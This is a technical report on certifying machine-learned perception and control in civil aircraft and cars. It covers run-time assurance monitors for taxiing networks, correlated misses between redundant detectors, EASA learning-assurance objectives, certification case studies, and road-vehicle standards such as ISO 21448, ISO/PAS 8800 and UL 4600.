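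The safety argument depends on the trusted parts (the monitor, the switch and the backup) rather than on the network. If the network's function requires assurance level A, Nagarajan and colleagues require level A for all three. The manufacturer must also show that, at every operating point, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can deal with it. If a backup steers by GPS, for example, the manufacturer must exclude places where buildings block the signal or provide another backup there.

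A cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center needs only a very simple monitor. The monitor checks the drone's position and ends the flight if the drone leaves a permitted area, to keep it from reaching a populated area.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

A monitor that waits until the aircraft is off the runway has waited too long. It has to switch while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose the backup simply brakes in a straight line. The aircraft stays on the runway if

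|y| + (vt + v²/2b) × sin θ + m < w

where y is its distance from the centreline, v its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, b the deceleration, θ the angle at which it is heading towards the edge, m an allowance for measurement error and w the distance from the centreline to the edge.

For example, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and heading 15 degrees off the centreline, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 1 m/s², needs 15 metres to stop and drifts 3.9 metres sideways in that distance. If the edge is 10 metres from the centreline and the measurement error is at most 1 metre, the monitor must switch before the aircraft is 5.1 metres off the centreline. At 2 metres per second, the monitor could wait until the aircraft is 8.2 metres off.

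*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration at the aerospace company Collins in which the monitor can command the aircraft to slow down before it commands a stop. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. The network finds the centreline in camera images, while the monitors estimate the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing or inertial sensors. To provoke errors, the developers trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, or the reverse. In the examples, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the mechanism works, but the examples do not measure how often it would miss an error.

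The monitors also depend on each other. The image-processing estimate can reset the GPS position, and the inertial estimate starts from one of the other two. If the image processing misidentified another painted line as the centreline, the error could spread to all three estimates.

Once the backup has taken over, the monitor needs a rule for returning control. Nagarajan and colleagues warn of chattering, in which the system switches rapidly back and forth. A designer can prevent this by having the monitor return control only when the aircraft is well inside the limits.

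### Learned controllers

This arrangement suits learned controllers whose inputs are a few measured quantities. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) combines a learned controller with run-time assurance on drones that stand in for spacecraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines the hazards of a learned autopilot for formation flight, in which run-time assurance prevents collisions and enforces a geofence.

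*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional backup each plan a route around another aircraft. A selector predicts the separation along both routes and chooses between them. The developers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. A verifier found that a collision-avoidance network from Boeing did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A separation check can catch such an error without using the network's weights, provided it runs early enough for the backup route to work.

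The selector in this demonstration gets the other aircraft's position from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast where they are. An aircraft without a transmitter would be missing from both predictions.

### False and missed alarms in taxiing

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, measured how well a monitor can recognise images that lead to an accident. They used Boeing's taxiing network, TaxiNet, to steer a simulated Cessna at 5 metres per second. For each starting position and heading x, they estimated

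V(x) = the smallest value of l during the next 10 seconds

where l is the distance to the runway edge, with a negative sign once the aircraft is off the runway. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway under TaxiNet's control, and the image from that starting point counts as dangerous. Simulating a million such runs would have taken about 70 days. A second network that approximates V reduced this to 15 hours, but its approximation errors also affect the labels.

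A third network, the monitor, learned to recognise dangerous images from 240,000 examples collected on three runways in the morning and at night. The test took place in evening light on the same runways and two new ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared two alarm thresholds. With the standard one, the monitor raises an alarm if its danger score is at least 0.5. They set the stricter one so that 99.5% of dangerous images held out of training would raise an alarm, which lowered the threshold to 0.019. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees the same average alarm rate for new dangerous images from the same distribution.

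| Runway | Dangerous images missed (standard, strict) | Correct decisions on all images (standard, strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant County, in training, clear sky | 1.2%, 0.5% | 95.3%, 90.5% |
| Newark, new, clear sky | 4.7%, 1.9% | 94.9%, 89.0% |
| San Francisco, new, clear sky | 0.6%, 0.1% | 84.8%, 72.3% |
| Average of all five, clear and overcast | 2.0%, 0.8% | 94.3%, 89.8% |

The strict threshold missed its 99.5% detection target in five of the ten combinations of runway and cloud, which can happen when the images differ from the calibration set. On the San Francisco runway it detected nearly every dangerous image, but it raised false alarms on more than a quarter of all images. An airline would be unlikely to accept a system that intervened so often. Recalibrating with images from the test runways brought the average detection rate to 99.5% but caused even more false alarms.

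These are rates per image, and a taxi run consists of many similar images. The missed images cluster near the boundary between safe and dangerous states. The monitor also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which were absent from its training data. It could miss many images in a row as an aircraft taxis on that runway.

Chakraborty and colleagues then connected the monitor to a backup controller that lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for every image that triggers an alarm. Although the monitor detected about 99% of dangerous images, the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway fell by only 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%.

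Part of the reason is probably that V is calculated for TaxiNet, not for the backup. An alarm means that TaxiNet will fail, but by then it may be too late for the backup to prevent the failure. At the 25 images a second that the whole system achieved, the backup needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second. A designer therefore has to calculate V for the backup and make the system switch while that value is still positive.

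*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* describes a simpler guard for TaxiNet, which uses rules based on patterns in the network's internal values that accompany large errors. If an image breaks a rule, the system takes another image, and after several rejections in a row it stops or enters a safe mode. The rules rejected 1,983 of 11,108 test images. These included 1,143 of the 3,333 images (34%) for which TaxiNet put the heading in the wrong one of three classes, and 840 of the 7,775 images (11%) that it classified correctly.

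The guard raised accuracy on the remaining images from 70% to 76%, which is useful but far from enough for a safety barrier. Taking another image may also help less than the analysis assumes, because the next image is nearly the same and the guard may well reject it for the same reason. Three rejections in a row may therefore be more common than the roughly 0.6% expected if rejections were independent.

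### Objects that no sensor reported

A monitor for taxiing can compare the network's estimate with GPS because both give the aircraft's position. A traffic detector has no such reference for an aircraft that appears only in its camera image. If the detector misses a glider straight ahead, the controller stays on course until the collision, with height, speed and bank angle all within limits. A monitor that checks the command against the tracked traffic detects no conflict, because the glider is not being tracked.

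Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for a geofence, but a monitor that confirms the sky ahead is empty has to solve the same problem as the detector.

Developers often check the detector's input with an out-of-distribution monitor, which tries to recognise images that differ from the training data. Cima and colleagues consider such a check essential for any performance guarantee on new data, because the guarantee covers only data like the test data.

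In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), simple methods for detecting unfamiliar images often give familiar and unfamiliar images overlapping scores, so any threshold lets some unfamiliar images through or rejects some familiar ones. It can also be unclear what counts as unfamiliar. If the training images show snow by day and clear skies at night, snow at night is a new combination of known features. Valentin asks whether a monitor should reject such a combination even if the network handles it well.

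A network can also fail on ordinary images. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) searched for failures of TaxiNet in simulated daylight, with the aircraft starting at most 8 metres from the centreline and 30 degrees off its direction. TaxiNet was supposed to reach the centreline within 10 seconds, which was possible from all these positions, but the search easily found cases in which it did not. Chakraborty and colleagues found a case where TaxiNet followed a marking at the side of the runway in clear morning light and left the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see and the aircraft taxied correctly, so a monitor that intervened only in darkness would have interrupted the correct run and missed the failure.

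Uncertainty estimates have a similar weakness. A common method trains several networks and raises an alarm when their answers differ. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights. The five agreed on a wrong answer in some dangerous states and disagreed in some safe states near the centreline. Changing the alarm threshold did not fix this. Another method, which compares an input's effect on the weights with what training produced, did somewhat better but still missed many of the dangerous states.

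Even a perfect estimate of the network's error would not be enough to predict accidents, because the controller later corrected some large errors, while some small ones added up until the aircraft left the runway. A certifier should therefore ask how many accidents a monitor prevents, as well as how many wrong outputs it detects.

### Two detectors and their shared misses

A second detector can notice an object that the first one missed. Suppose each misses one object in 1,000, and the system reacts if either reports something. With independent misses, both miss the same object with probability 0.001², or once in a million. Now suppose that a share c of each detector's misses comes from objects that both always miss. With p as the miss rate of each detector, the probability that both miss an object is about

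cp + ((1 − c)p)²

For c = 0.1 and p = 0.001, this is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about once in 10,000. The pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the detectors failed independently. A third detector with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the first term would stay the same. Accepting every report also roughly doubles the false alarms if the two detectors raise them independently.

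Networks that differ only in their seed share far more than a tenth of their errors. Summers and Dinneen's measurements give a lower limit on this overlap. Two networks disagree on every image that exactly one of them gets wrong, so if each has error rate e and they disagree on a share d of the images, both are wrong on at least a share e − d/2.

| Images | Error rate of each network | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong, at least |
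|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86% | 0.007% | 0.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 4.65% |
| ImageNet | 28.1% | 7.9% | 17.75% |

At least 46% to 67% of each network's errors are therefore shared. Some of these errors may come from mislabeled test images, and classification errors are not the same as missed aircraft. But if two detectors each missed one in 1,000 aircraft and shared half of their misses, using both would only reduce the miss rate to one in 2,000.

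Using a different architecture removes errors that come from the architecture, such as a layer that discards the few pixels of a distant aircraft, but not errors that come from the training data. A network of any design could have learned to recognise horses by the photographer's watermark if it had trained on the same pictures. A certification study published by NASA relies on two dissimilar networks, and the value of such a pair depends on how often both networks miss the same object.

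Separate training data help only if they don't lack the same kinds of images. Two companies may collect their own images and still both have very few of gliders against snow. Using a different sensor changes more than using different training data. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced TaxiNet's estimate with a simulated GPS position after each alarm, far fewer starting states led the aircraft off the runway. They gave the GPS random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre and 1 degree, unrelated to the camera's errors. But real sensors can fail together, for example if heavy rain affects both a camera and a lidar.

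A manufacturer can measure the overlap in the two detectors' misses by running both on the same objects and counting the joint misses. For a joint miss rate of about one in a million, the second detector may miss at most about one in 1,000 of the objects that the first misses. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 misses by the first detector without a joint miss, and therefore about three million independent objects. Testing the pair directly would take no longer, as with Butler and Finelli's redundant programs.

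### What the monitor itself must offer

For the traffic system, the value of a monitor depends on the failure.

| Failure | Possible check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Controller exceeds a height or speed limit | Compare the command and the aircraft's state with the limits | Errors in the monitor's measurements |
| Controller steers towards a tracked aircraft | Predict the separation | Wrong or missing tracks |
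| Detector stops working | Detect missing or late output | Loss of the function |
| Detector reports an aircraft that does not exist | Compare with another sensor | Unnecessary manoeuvres |
| Detector misses an aircraft | Compare with another sensor | Aircraft that both miss |

If a pilot can take over watching for traffic, a warning that the detector has stopped working is enough. An aircraft without a pilot also needs a backup that can avoid traffic.

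Durand and colleagues therefore reasonably rely on conventional systems around the network where those systems can measure the danger independently. For missed aircraft, Cima and colleagues are more convincing when they refuse to lower the assurance level because of an outside monitor. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 0.8% of these errors. Even if the backup always succeeds, about eight dangerous errors per million hours would get through, a rate that meets the limit for a major failure condition but not for a hazardous one.

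A person can also serve as the backup. Boeing (2025) describes tests at NASA's Ames Research Center in which the crew of a Cessna Caravan confirmed each digital taxi instruction and then either followed it by hand or switched on automatic taxiing. But a pilot needs time to notice an error and react, and the switching condition should include this time as well as the delay of the brakes.

Although the network's training is not repeatable, the monitor's decisions should be deterministic on the installed computer, and the manufacturer should test values just on either side of each threshold. A log of the measurements, the limit and the time of each switch lets an investigator check the decision. The GPS rule for taxiing can give a complete explanation, such as a predicted offset of 10.3 metres against a limit of 10 metres. The image monitor of Chakraborty and colleagues can give only a score,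 and it is itself a network with the same lack of traceability.

A monitor that checks position or separation can stay the same when the manufacturer retrains the network. The rules for TaxiNet's internal values and the image monitor both depend on how one particular set of weights fails, so the manufacturer would have to derive and test them again after retraining. This would remove much of the ease of updating that ASTM lists as a benefit of run-time assurance.

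## Certification trials and rules for civil aircraft and road vehicles

As of early October 2026, no authority appears to have announced approval of a neural network for perception or control in a civil aircraft. One air-traffic detector was partway through the approval process, and research teams had applied the rules to smaller examples. Cars that rely on trained networks are already on sale because road authorities assess the whole vehicle or, in the United States, let the manufacturer certify it.

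### How far aircraft applications have come

Daedalean's traffic detector has the longest public record. Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* reports that Avidyne, the company's avionics partner, applied to the FAA in December 2021 to install the system, under the name PilotEye, in a list of aircraft models. EASA reviews the application in parallel. Daedalean states that the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a certification review item in April 2022. Authorities use these project documents to settle how an applicant can show compliance where the normal guidance doesn't fit.

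The planned assurance level is C, which Daedalean considers appropriate for a system that only assists the pilot (Avionics News, 2023). Cima and colleagues rate one failure of such a system as hazardous, which would require level B on a large aeroplane. The FAA's guidance for light piston aircraft allows level C for hazardous failures, which may explain the choice.

The expected approval date for PilotEye has slipped repeatedly. In May 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne was aiming for approval that year. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) later gave early 2025. In late 2025, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the system had passed two of four audits and that the third had begun that summer. In normal FAA practice, the four audits cover planning, development,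 verification and final compliance. PilotEye had therefore reached verification, the stage where the usual software methods are least suited to neural networks.

In January 2026 the defence manufacturer Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean. In its announcement, Destinus (2026) described Daedalean's technology as "certified" but named no certificate, aircraft or authority. It also put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of overseeing military programmes. The delay could have commercial as well as technical causes, so it doesn't show that the network failed a test.

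The FAA has gone further with a much simpler function. The aerospace company Collins replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how Collins submitted the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

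The agreement is a precedent for what evidence the FAA will accept, but it settles the method of approval and does not approve a product. A network that recommends an altitude also avoids the hardest problem in perception, because its inputs are a few measured quantities and engineers can check its answers against the calculation it replaces.

### Learning assurance

EASA uses the term learning assurance for the planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. Its concept paper sets out objectives for learning assurance that applicants can use before binding rules exist. The paper also classifies systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person, and Level 3 systems are highly automated. These levels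 are separate from assurance levels A to E.

The development process has the shape of a W. Conventional aircraft development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and Daedalean added another V for learning. Cima and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The developers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the data and the network.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
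3. They choose the architecture, the performance measures and the training software.
4. They train candidate networks and use validation data to select one.
5. They evaluate the selected network on the test set.
6. They convert it for the onboard computer and check its speed, memory use and accuracy there.
7. Someone independent checks that the developers used the right data correctly throughout.

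At first, EASA will accept only networks at assurance level C or below that developers train on labelled examples before the system enters service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also won't lower a network's assurance level just because the network is part of a larger system.

#### Data

EASA wants developers to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and then to verify that their data meet the definition. Developers must also record which data and training run produced each version of the network.

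*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer could prepare data and set performance requirements to certify a camera system that detects other aircraft. The developer lists the expected conditions and how common each one is, then collects a separate certification dataset, at least on different flights and preferably through an independent organisation. The developer also records the source and labels of each image. Performance requirements apply to particular situations as well as to the average, so that good results on distant aircraft can't offset missed detections of close ones.

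They also list what determines the network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the inference code and the input image. They acknowledge that this list is complete only if training and inference are both deterministic.

#### Stability of training

Under EASA's objective LM-11, the applicant has to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, considering how the result changes when training examples or labels change slightly, or when training starts from different random weights. Gariel and colleagues summarise the first EASA and Daedalean study as recommending that learning be "repeatable and convergent".

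A developer can supply this evidence by training the network repeatedly. Most well-tuned recipes would pass if only average accuracy had to repeat, but they would fail if individual answers had to repeat, as the experiments of Summers and Dinneen showed. Deterministic software could make the weights repeat exactly, but that would hide the instability without reducing it. The most useful analysis would compare several runs object by object on the dangerous cases, and the applicant and the authority would have to agree on how much the runs may differ.

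#### Stability of the trained network

Under the next objective, LM-12, the frozen network's output should not change sharply when the input changes slightly, anywhere in the operational design domain. For the traffic detector, a developer can shift images by a pixel, replay video frame by frame and count how often a detection disappears. Verification tools can prove stability around single images, but no current method can prove it for every view of every aircraft in good visibility, so the evidence always covers only a sample of those views.

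#### Performance on new data

Objective LM-04 asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network may do on new data, which is called a generalisation bound. The simplest bound uses a test set that played no part in development. If the test set has n independent images, then with confidence 1 − δ

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.012. A detector with a measured error rate of 2% would therefore have a true rate below 3.2%. This guarantee holds only for images drawn from the same conditions as the test set, and it is far too loose for rare failures.

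Other bounds use the training data and a measure of the network's complexity. In a classical bound, the term added to the training error grows roughly with √(d/m), where m is the number of training images and d is at least about as large as the number of weights. For 100 million weights and a million images, this gives 10, or 1,000%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound provides no information. Newer theory gives tighter bounds in some cases, but an applicant would still rely mainly on the test set. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways to meet its learning objectives, including this one.

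#### From the laboratory to the aircraft

The applicant must document every change made to the network after training, such as reducing its numerical precision, and show that the change doesn't degrade the network's behaviour. If the onboard computer changes later, the applicant must analyse which objectives need new evidence. A developer can largely meet these requirements today by shipping one finished inference engine and replaying the test images on the installed computer.

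EASA prefers that applicants not base their safety arguments on the training software. An applicant who claims that the training process reliably produces a safe network has to qualify the training environment, which means showing that its tools can be trusted. Most applicants will probably avoid that claim and rely on tests of the frozen network.

#### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by who needs the explanation. Development explainability is for engineers, auditors and investigators, who want to know why a network gave a certain output and whether it will do so again. Operational explainability is for the pilot or air traffic controller, who needs understandable and relevant information in time to act on it. EASA also expects the system to record data in service for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

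Heat maps may help an engineer debug the traffic detector, but a pilot would gain little from them. A display showing where the traffic is, how long remains before a collision and whether the camera is working would be more helpful, and a manufacturer can test it with crews in a simulator. When the detector misses an aircraft without any warning, the pilot has no alert to interpret.

Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps and rules extracted from a network as possible development evidence. EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight isn't achievable. This concession is sensible because explanation methods are poor at revealing unsuspected faults, but it means the objective doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the network.

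### An airport-sign detector at level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tested how far the existing software standard could be extended. Their system uses a camera to find and read signs beside taxiways. An earlier version only informed the pilot and needed level D. The new one can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, so it needs level C. A third version, for fully autonomous taxiing, would need level A or B, and the team left it for future work.

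To reach level C, the team added a second detector. The two detectors are a YOLOv2 network written in MATLAB, which finds and classifies signs in a single stage, and a Faster R-CNN written in Python, which first proposes regions and then examines them. Different people developed the two networks, which were trained on images from different flight simulators. A conventional monitor passes on the YOLOv2 result only if both networks detect the same type of sign and their boxes overlap sufficiently.

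The team then went through 23 objectives from DO-178C and its supplement on models. These were objectives that level C adds to level D or that the earlier study had not covered.

| Result claimed | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Verifiable requirements, reviewed test procedures, accurate algorithms |
| Met by testing the trained model instead of the final code | 4 | Code complies with the design and is robust |
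| Justified by the two-network design | 5 | Tracing requirements to the design, test coverage of the code |

Treating the trained network as the software's detailed design made many of the 14 objectives possible to meet. Under this interpretation, testing the network also shows that the design meets its requirements. In its detailed list, the team relies on the two-network design for only four of the five objectives in the last row. Two of those four depend on tracing requirements to the network, which the team considers impractical, and the other two concern test coverage, for which it found no meaningful measure. The fifth objective concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control, and the team left it out because conventional methods can handle it.

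The second network guards against some of the errors that tracing and coverage are meant to expose, but it does not help when both networks fail to detect the same sign. Using two simulators probably makes shared errors less likely, but both datasets follow the same list of conditions, so anything missing from that list is missing from both.

The list is a good example of a testable data requirement. It names three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. The team tagged every image with these conditions and used a tool to count how many images met each requirement. However, the conditions form 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, and the YOLOv2 data come from the earlier study, which used about 500 synthetic images. Those images may include both snow and dusk but not snow at dusk from every distance.

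The monitor's threshold is also quite permissive, accepting two boxes if they share at least 32% of the total area they cover. Equal-sized boxes meet it when each covers only about half of the other. The team chose the threshold so that the system would give an output at least 95% of the time, based on a curve fitted to the overlaps in one test set. The curve's published standard deviation, 0.54, can't be correct, because values between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.66 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.47. A certifier would ask for a corrected calculation and a measured rate of wrong outputs, which the study does not provide.

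The design also conflicts with EASA's policy. Dmitriev and colleagues assign each network only level D, because conventional practice allows two dissimilar level D parts to support a level C system. This depends on the two parts failing independently, and EASA is reluctant to grant such lower levels to learned components. The study shows that an applicant can organise the evidence for level C within the existing standard, but it is still unclear whether an authority would accept the argument.

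### A small network and three overarching properties

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw used a much simpler network to compare EASA's objectives with a method that NASA and the FAA helped develop. Their system, ADIMA, identifies the colour and condition of LEDs from how their voltage changes with current. It would need level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire, which they rate as catastrophic.

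ADIMA contains two networks. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each voltage curve, and a large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar device. A classifier then predicts the LED's colour. The data consist of 1,600 curves from 80 LEDs, 20 in each of four colours, with each LED measured 20 times.

The classifier recognised every LED in the training and validation data, but it also labelled all curves from motors and unconnected ports as LEDs, usually with about 100% confidence. It correctly identified 83.3% of artificially aged LEDs. The autoencoder handled motors and empty ports correctly, but it marked 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged ones as new. The team accepts these errors because an aged LED still lights up.

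In a later test, the autoencoder let through a different type of green LED, which was then classified as blue because its curve resembled that of a blue LED. The team had not anticipated every relevant device, even though the task involved only four colours and one electrical measurement.

#### EASA's objectives

Luettig and colleagues met most of the EASA objectives they considered applicable, and found the work similar to ordinary development under DO-178C. The objectives they did not meet include the generalisation bound and the analysis of training stability. EASA's guidance waives both at level D, so the cabin version would not need them but the emergency version would. Some of the other unmet objectives were organisational, such as verification by people independent of the developers.

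The requirements on human factors and explainability were set aside because the crew never interacts with the system. This is reasonable for operational explanations, but an engineer investigating why a green LED became blue would still need a development explanation.

#### The overarching properties

The other method replaces a long list of objectives with three properties that the applicant has to argue for:

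- Intent: the specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want the system to do.
- Correctness: the system does what the specification requires under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant breaks each property into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A defeater is a doubt that would invalidate a step. For the emergency version, Luettig and colleagues could not resolve several defeaters. They could not show that the list of operating conditions was complete, that they had thought of every unfamiliar device, or that they had identified every source of unintended behaviour. They also had no measure of whether the test data were sufficient.

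The desired behaviour allows about one error in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million independent trials without an error, so 1,600 curves from 80 LEDs are far too few. If the team split the data by curve, the validation set also contains new measurements of LEDs used in training, which makes the perfect score less informative.

The overarching properties make these weaknesses easier to see than a checklist does, because an unsupported claim stays visible in the argument. However, they don't include a standard for how strong the evidence for each claim must be. A camera-based detector would have the same defeaters on a much larger scale.

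### The state of the aviation rules

European regulators began with general standards, while the FAA began with particular applications. Neither had a complete set of binding requirements for learned components by October 2026.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025, comments closed March 2026, responses pending in September | Systems that assist people or work with them |
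| EASA concept paper, latest issue | Published June 2026 as guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 automation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Networks trained on labelled data that stay fixed in service, up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 as a strategy | Fixed networks first, starting with less critical functions |

EASA presents its proposal as aviation's response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that a second proposal will adapt these standards to individual areas of aviation. The June concept paper only prepares for later rules. Its additions include symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic and knowledge instead of learned weights, and operations in which the human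 user is remote or absent.

ED-324/ARP6983 is a planned joint standard from EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart, SAE International. In August 2025, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the end of 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a study of what reinforcement learning would require. For now, a manufacturer of a learned controller has EASA guidance to work from but no industry standard.

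The FAA uses its existing rules wherever they fit and agrees on special methods project by project. This lets a simple application proceed before the general rules are ready. But later applicants may not be able to use the agreed methods, because little of an agreement about a small altitude network applies to cameras.

### When a car's detector works as designed and is still wrong

Four documents deal differently with the case where a car's camera misses a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road even though every component works.

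ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, grades each hazard from a malfunction by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The developer must then show that the computer, the memory and the software run the network as specified. If they do and the network still misses a pedestrian, that failure largely falls outside the standard.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard of 2022, covers failures such as a network missing a person in a dark coat on an unlit road. The network has an insufficiency, and the combination of dark coat and unlit road triggers it. The developer must look for such conditions, estimate their risk and reduce it, for example by adding a thermal camera or lowering the permitted speed at night. They must also argue that the remaining unknown hazards are acceptably rare. Directed searches and long test drives can support this argument,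 but neither shows that the developer has found every triggering condition.

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in December 2024, applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The developer derives requirements for the network from those for the vehicle. For example, a requirement to stop for pedestrians at 50 km/h might become a minimum detection rate at 40 metres, with separate rates for dark clothing and for darkness. The specification sets no universal error rate for detectors, so the developer has to justify the chosen figure. The developer also has to show that the data cover these cases, that the tests are adequate and that monitoring continues after release.

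UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation now called UL Standards & Engagement, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle, meaning a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. It lists many topics that the developer must address or justify omitting. A question about people who cross away from a crosswalk, for example, would have challenged the assumption behind Uber's software in the Tempe crash. An independent assessor reviews the case, and the developer uses data from vehicles in service to check whether the claims still hold. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for road performance.

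A safety case is most useful when its evidence comes from different sources. For example, a test of the detector, a simulation of the braking and a limit on the operational design domain may each look adequate alone but make different assumptions about the pedestrian. However, a persuasive safety case can rest on poor data, so its value depends heavily on the assessor.

### Self-certification and type approval

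In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve designs before sale. It buys some cars for testing, investigates suspected defects and can require a recall. Most federal standards concern equipment and crash protection. A 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking is more relevant to perception because it requires cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians in specified tests, including some in darkness. The rule was originally due to apply from 2029. Its tests are the same whether or not the car uses a neural network.

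In Europe and other countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant supervision. The manufacturer explains its safety concept, an auditor examines it, and a technical service tests the car on tracks and roads. Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021. In 2022 the European Union added rules for fully automated vehicles that also require a safety management system and reports on vehicles in service.

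Drive Pilot shows that a system with machine-learned perception can obtain civil approval when the authority examines the vehicle's behaviour. The approval did not require tracing the network's weights to requirements. It covered only driving in a motorway lane at up to 60 km/h, with a driver ready to take over on request.

The two schemes also differ when a manufacturer retrains the network. Under the UN type-approval rules, the manufacturer must assess whether a software update affects the approval and, if it does, apply for an extension before installing it. Under self-certification in the United States, the manufacturer can normally send the update to its cars on its own responsibility. Type approval lets the authority look for faults before the public is exposed to them, but a few days of track tests can't reveal rare failures. Self-certification relies more on crash reports and recalls,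 so some faults will be found only after the cars are on the road.

### Matching requirements to evidence

The table compares what the aviation and road rules ask for with the evidence a developer can produce.

| Requirement | Evidence that could meet it | What no method yet provides |
|---|---|---|
| Data cover the operating conditions | Tagged images, counts for each combination of conditions, separate test flights or drives | Proof that the list of conditions is complete |
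| Training is stable | Repeated runs compared object by object | An agreed limit on disagreement |
| The trained network is stable | Shifted images, video replay, proofs around single images | A proof for the whole operational design domain |
| Performance on new data has a known limit | Independent test set with a statistical bound | A bound tight enough for very rare failures |
| The installed network matches the tested one | Fixed inference engine, replay on the onboard computer | Little, if the configuration stays fixed |
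| Requirements trace to the design | Records linking requirements, images and network versions | A trace from a requirement to particular weights |
| Tests cover the design | Coverage of conditions and code | A measure of how much learned behaviour the tests exercised |
| Engineers can explain outputs | Heat maps or concept searches, followed by experiments | A reliable way to find unsuspected faults |
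| Operators can understand outputs | Trials of displays and warnings with users | A warning for every silent miss |
| Unknown hazards are acceptably rare | Directed search, road mileage, reports from service | A test that shows when the search is complete |

Most of these gaps matter less at level D, where a failure has minor consequences. At level C, a developer can combine large test sets with conventional safeguards. The gaps in rare-failure bounds and in the completeness of conditions are the strongest reasons to keep learned perception out of levels A and B, because more careful documentation would not close them.

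### Adapting the old standards or writing new ones

People who favour adapting the existing certification process argue that safety depends on what a function does to the aircraft. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry representative named Ford, who sees no need to "reinvent assurance" and would verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. The hazard analysis for a missed aircraft is the same whether a network or a conventional program missed it. Engineers and authorities already know the existing process, and the airport-sign study fitted most of the objectives it examined into that process. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the FAA and EASA are studying how established principles apply to learned software.

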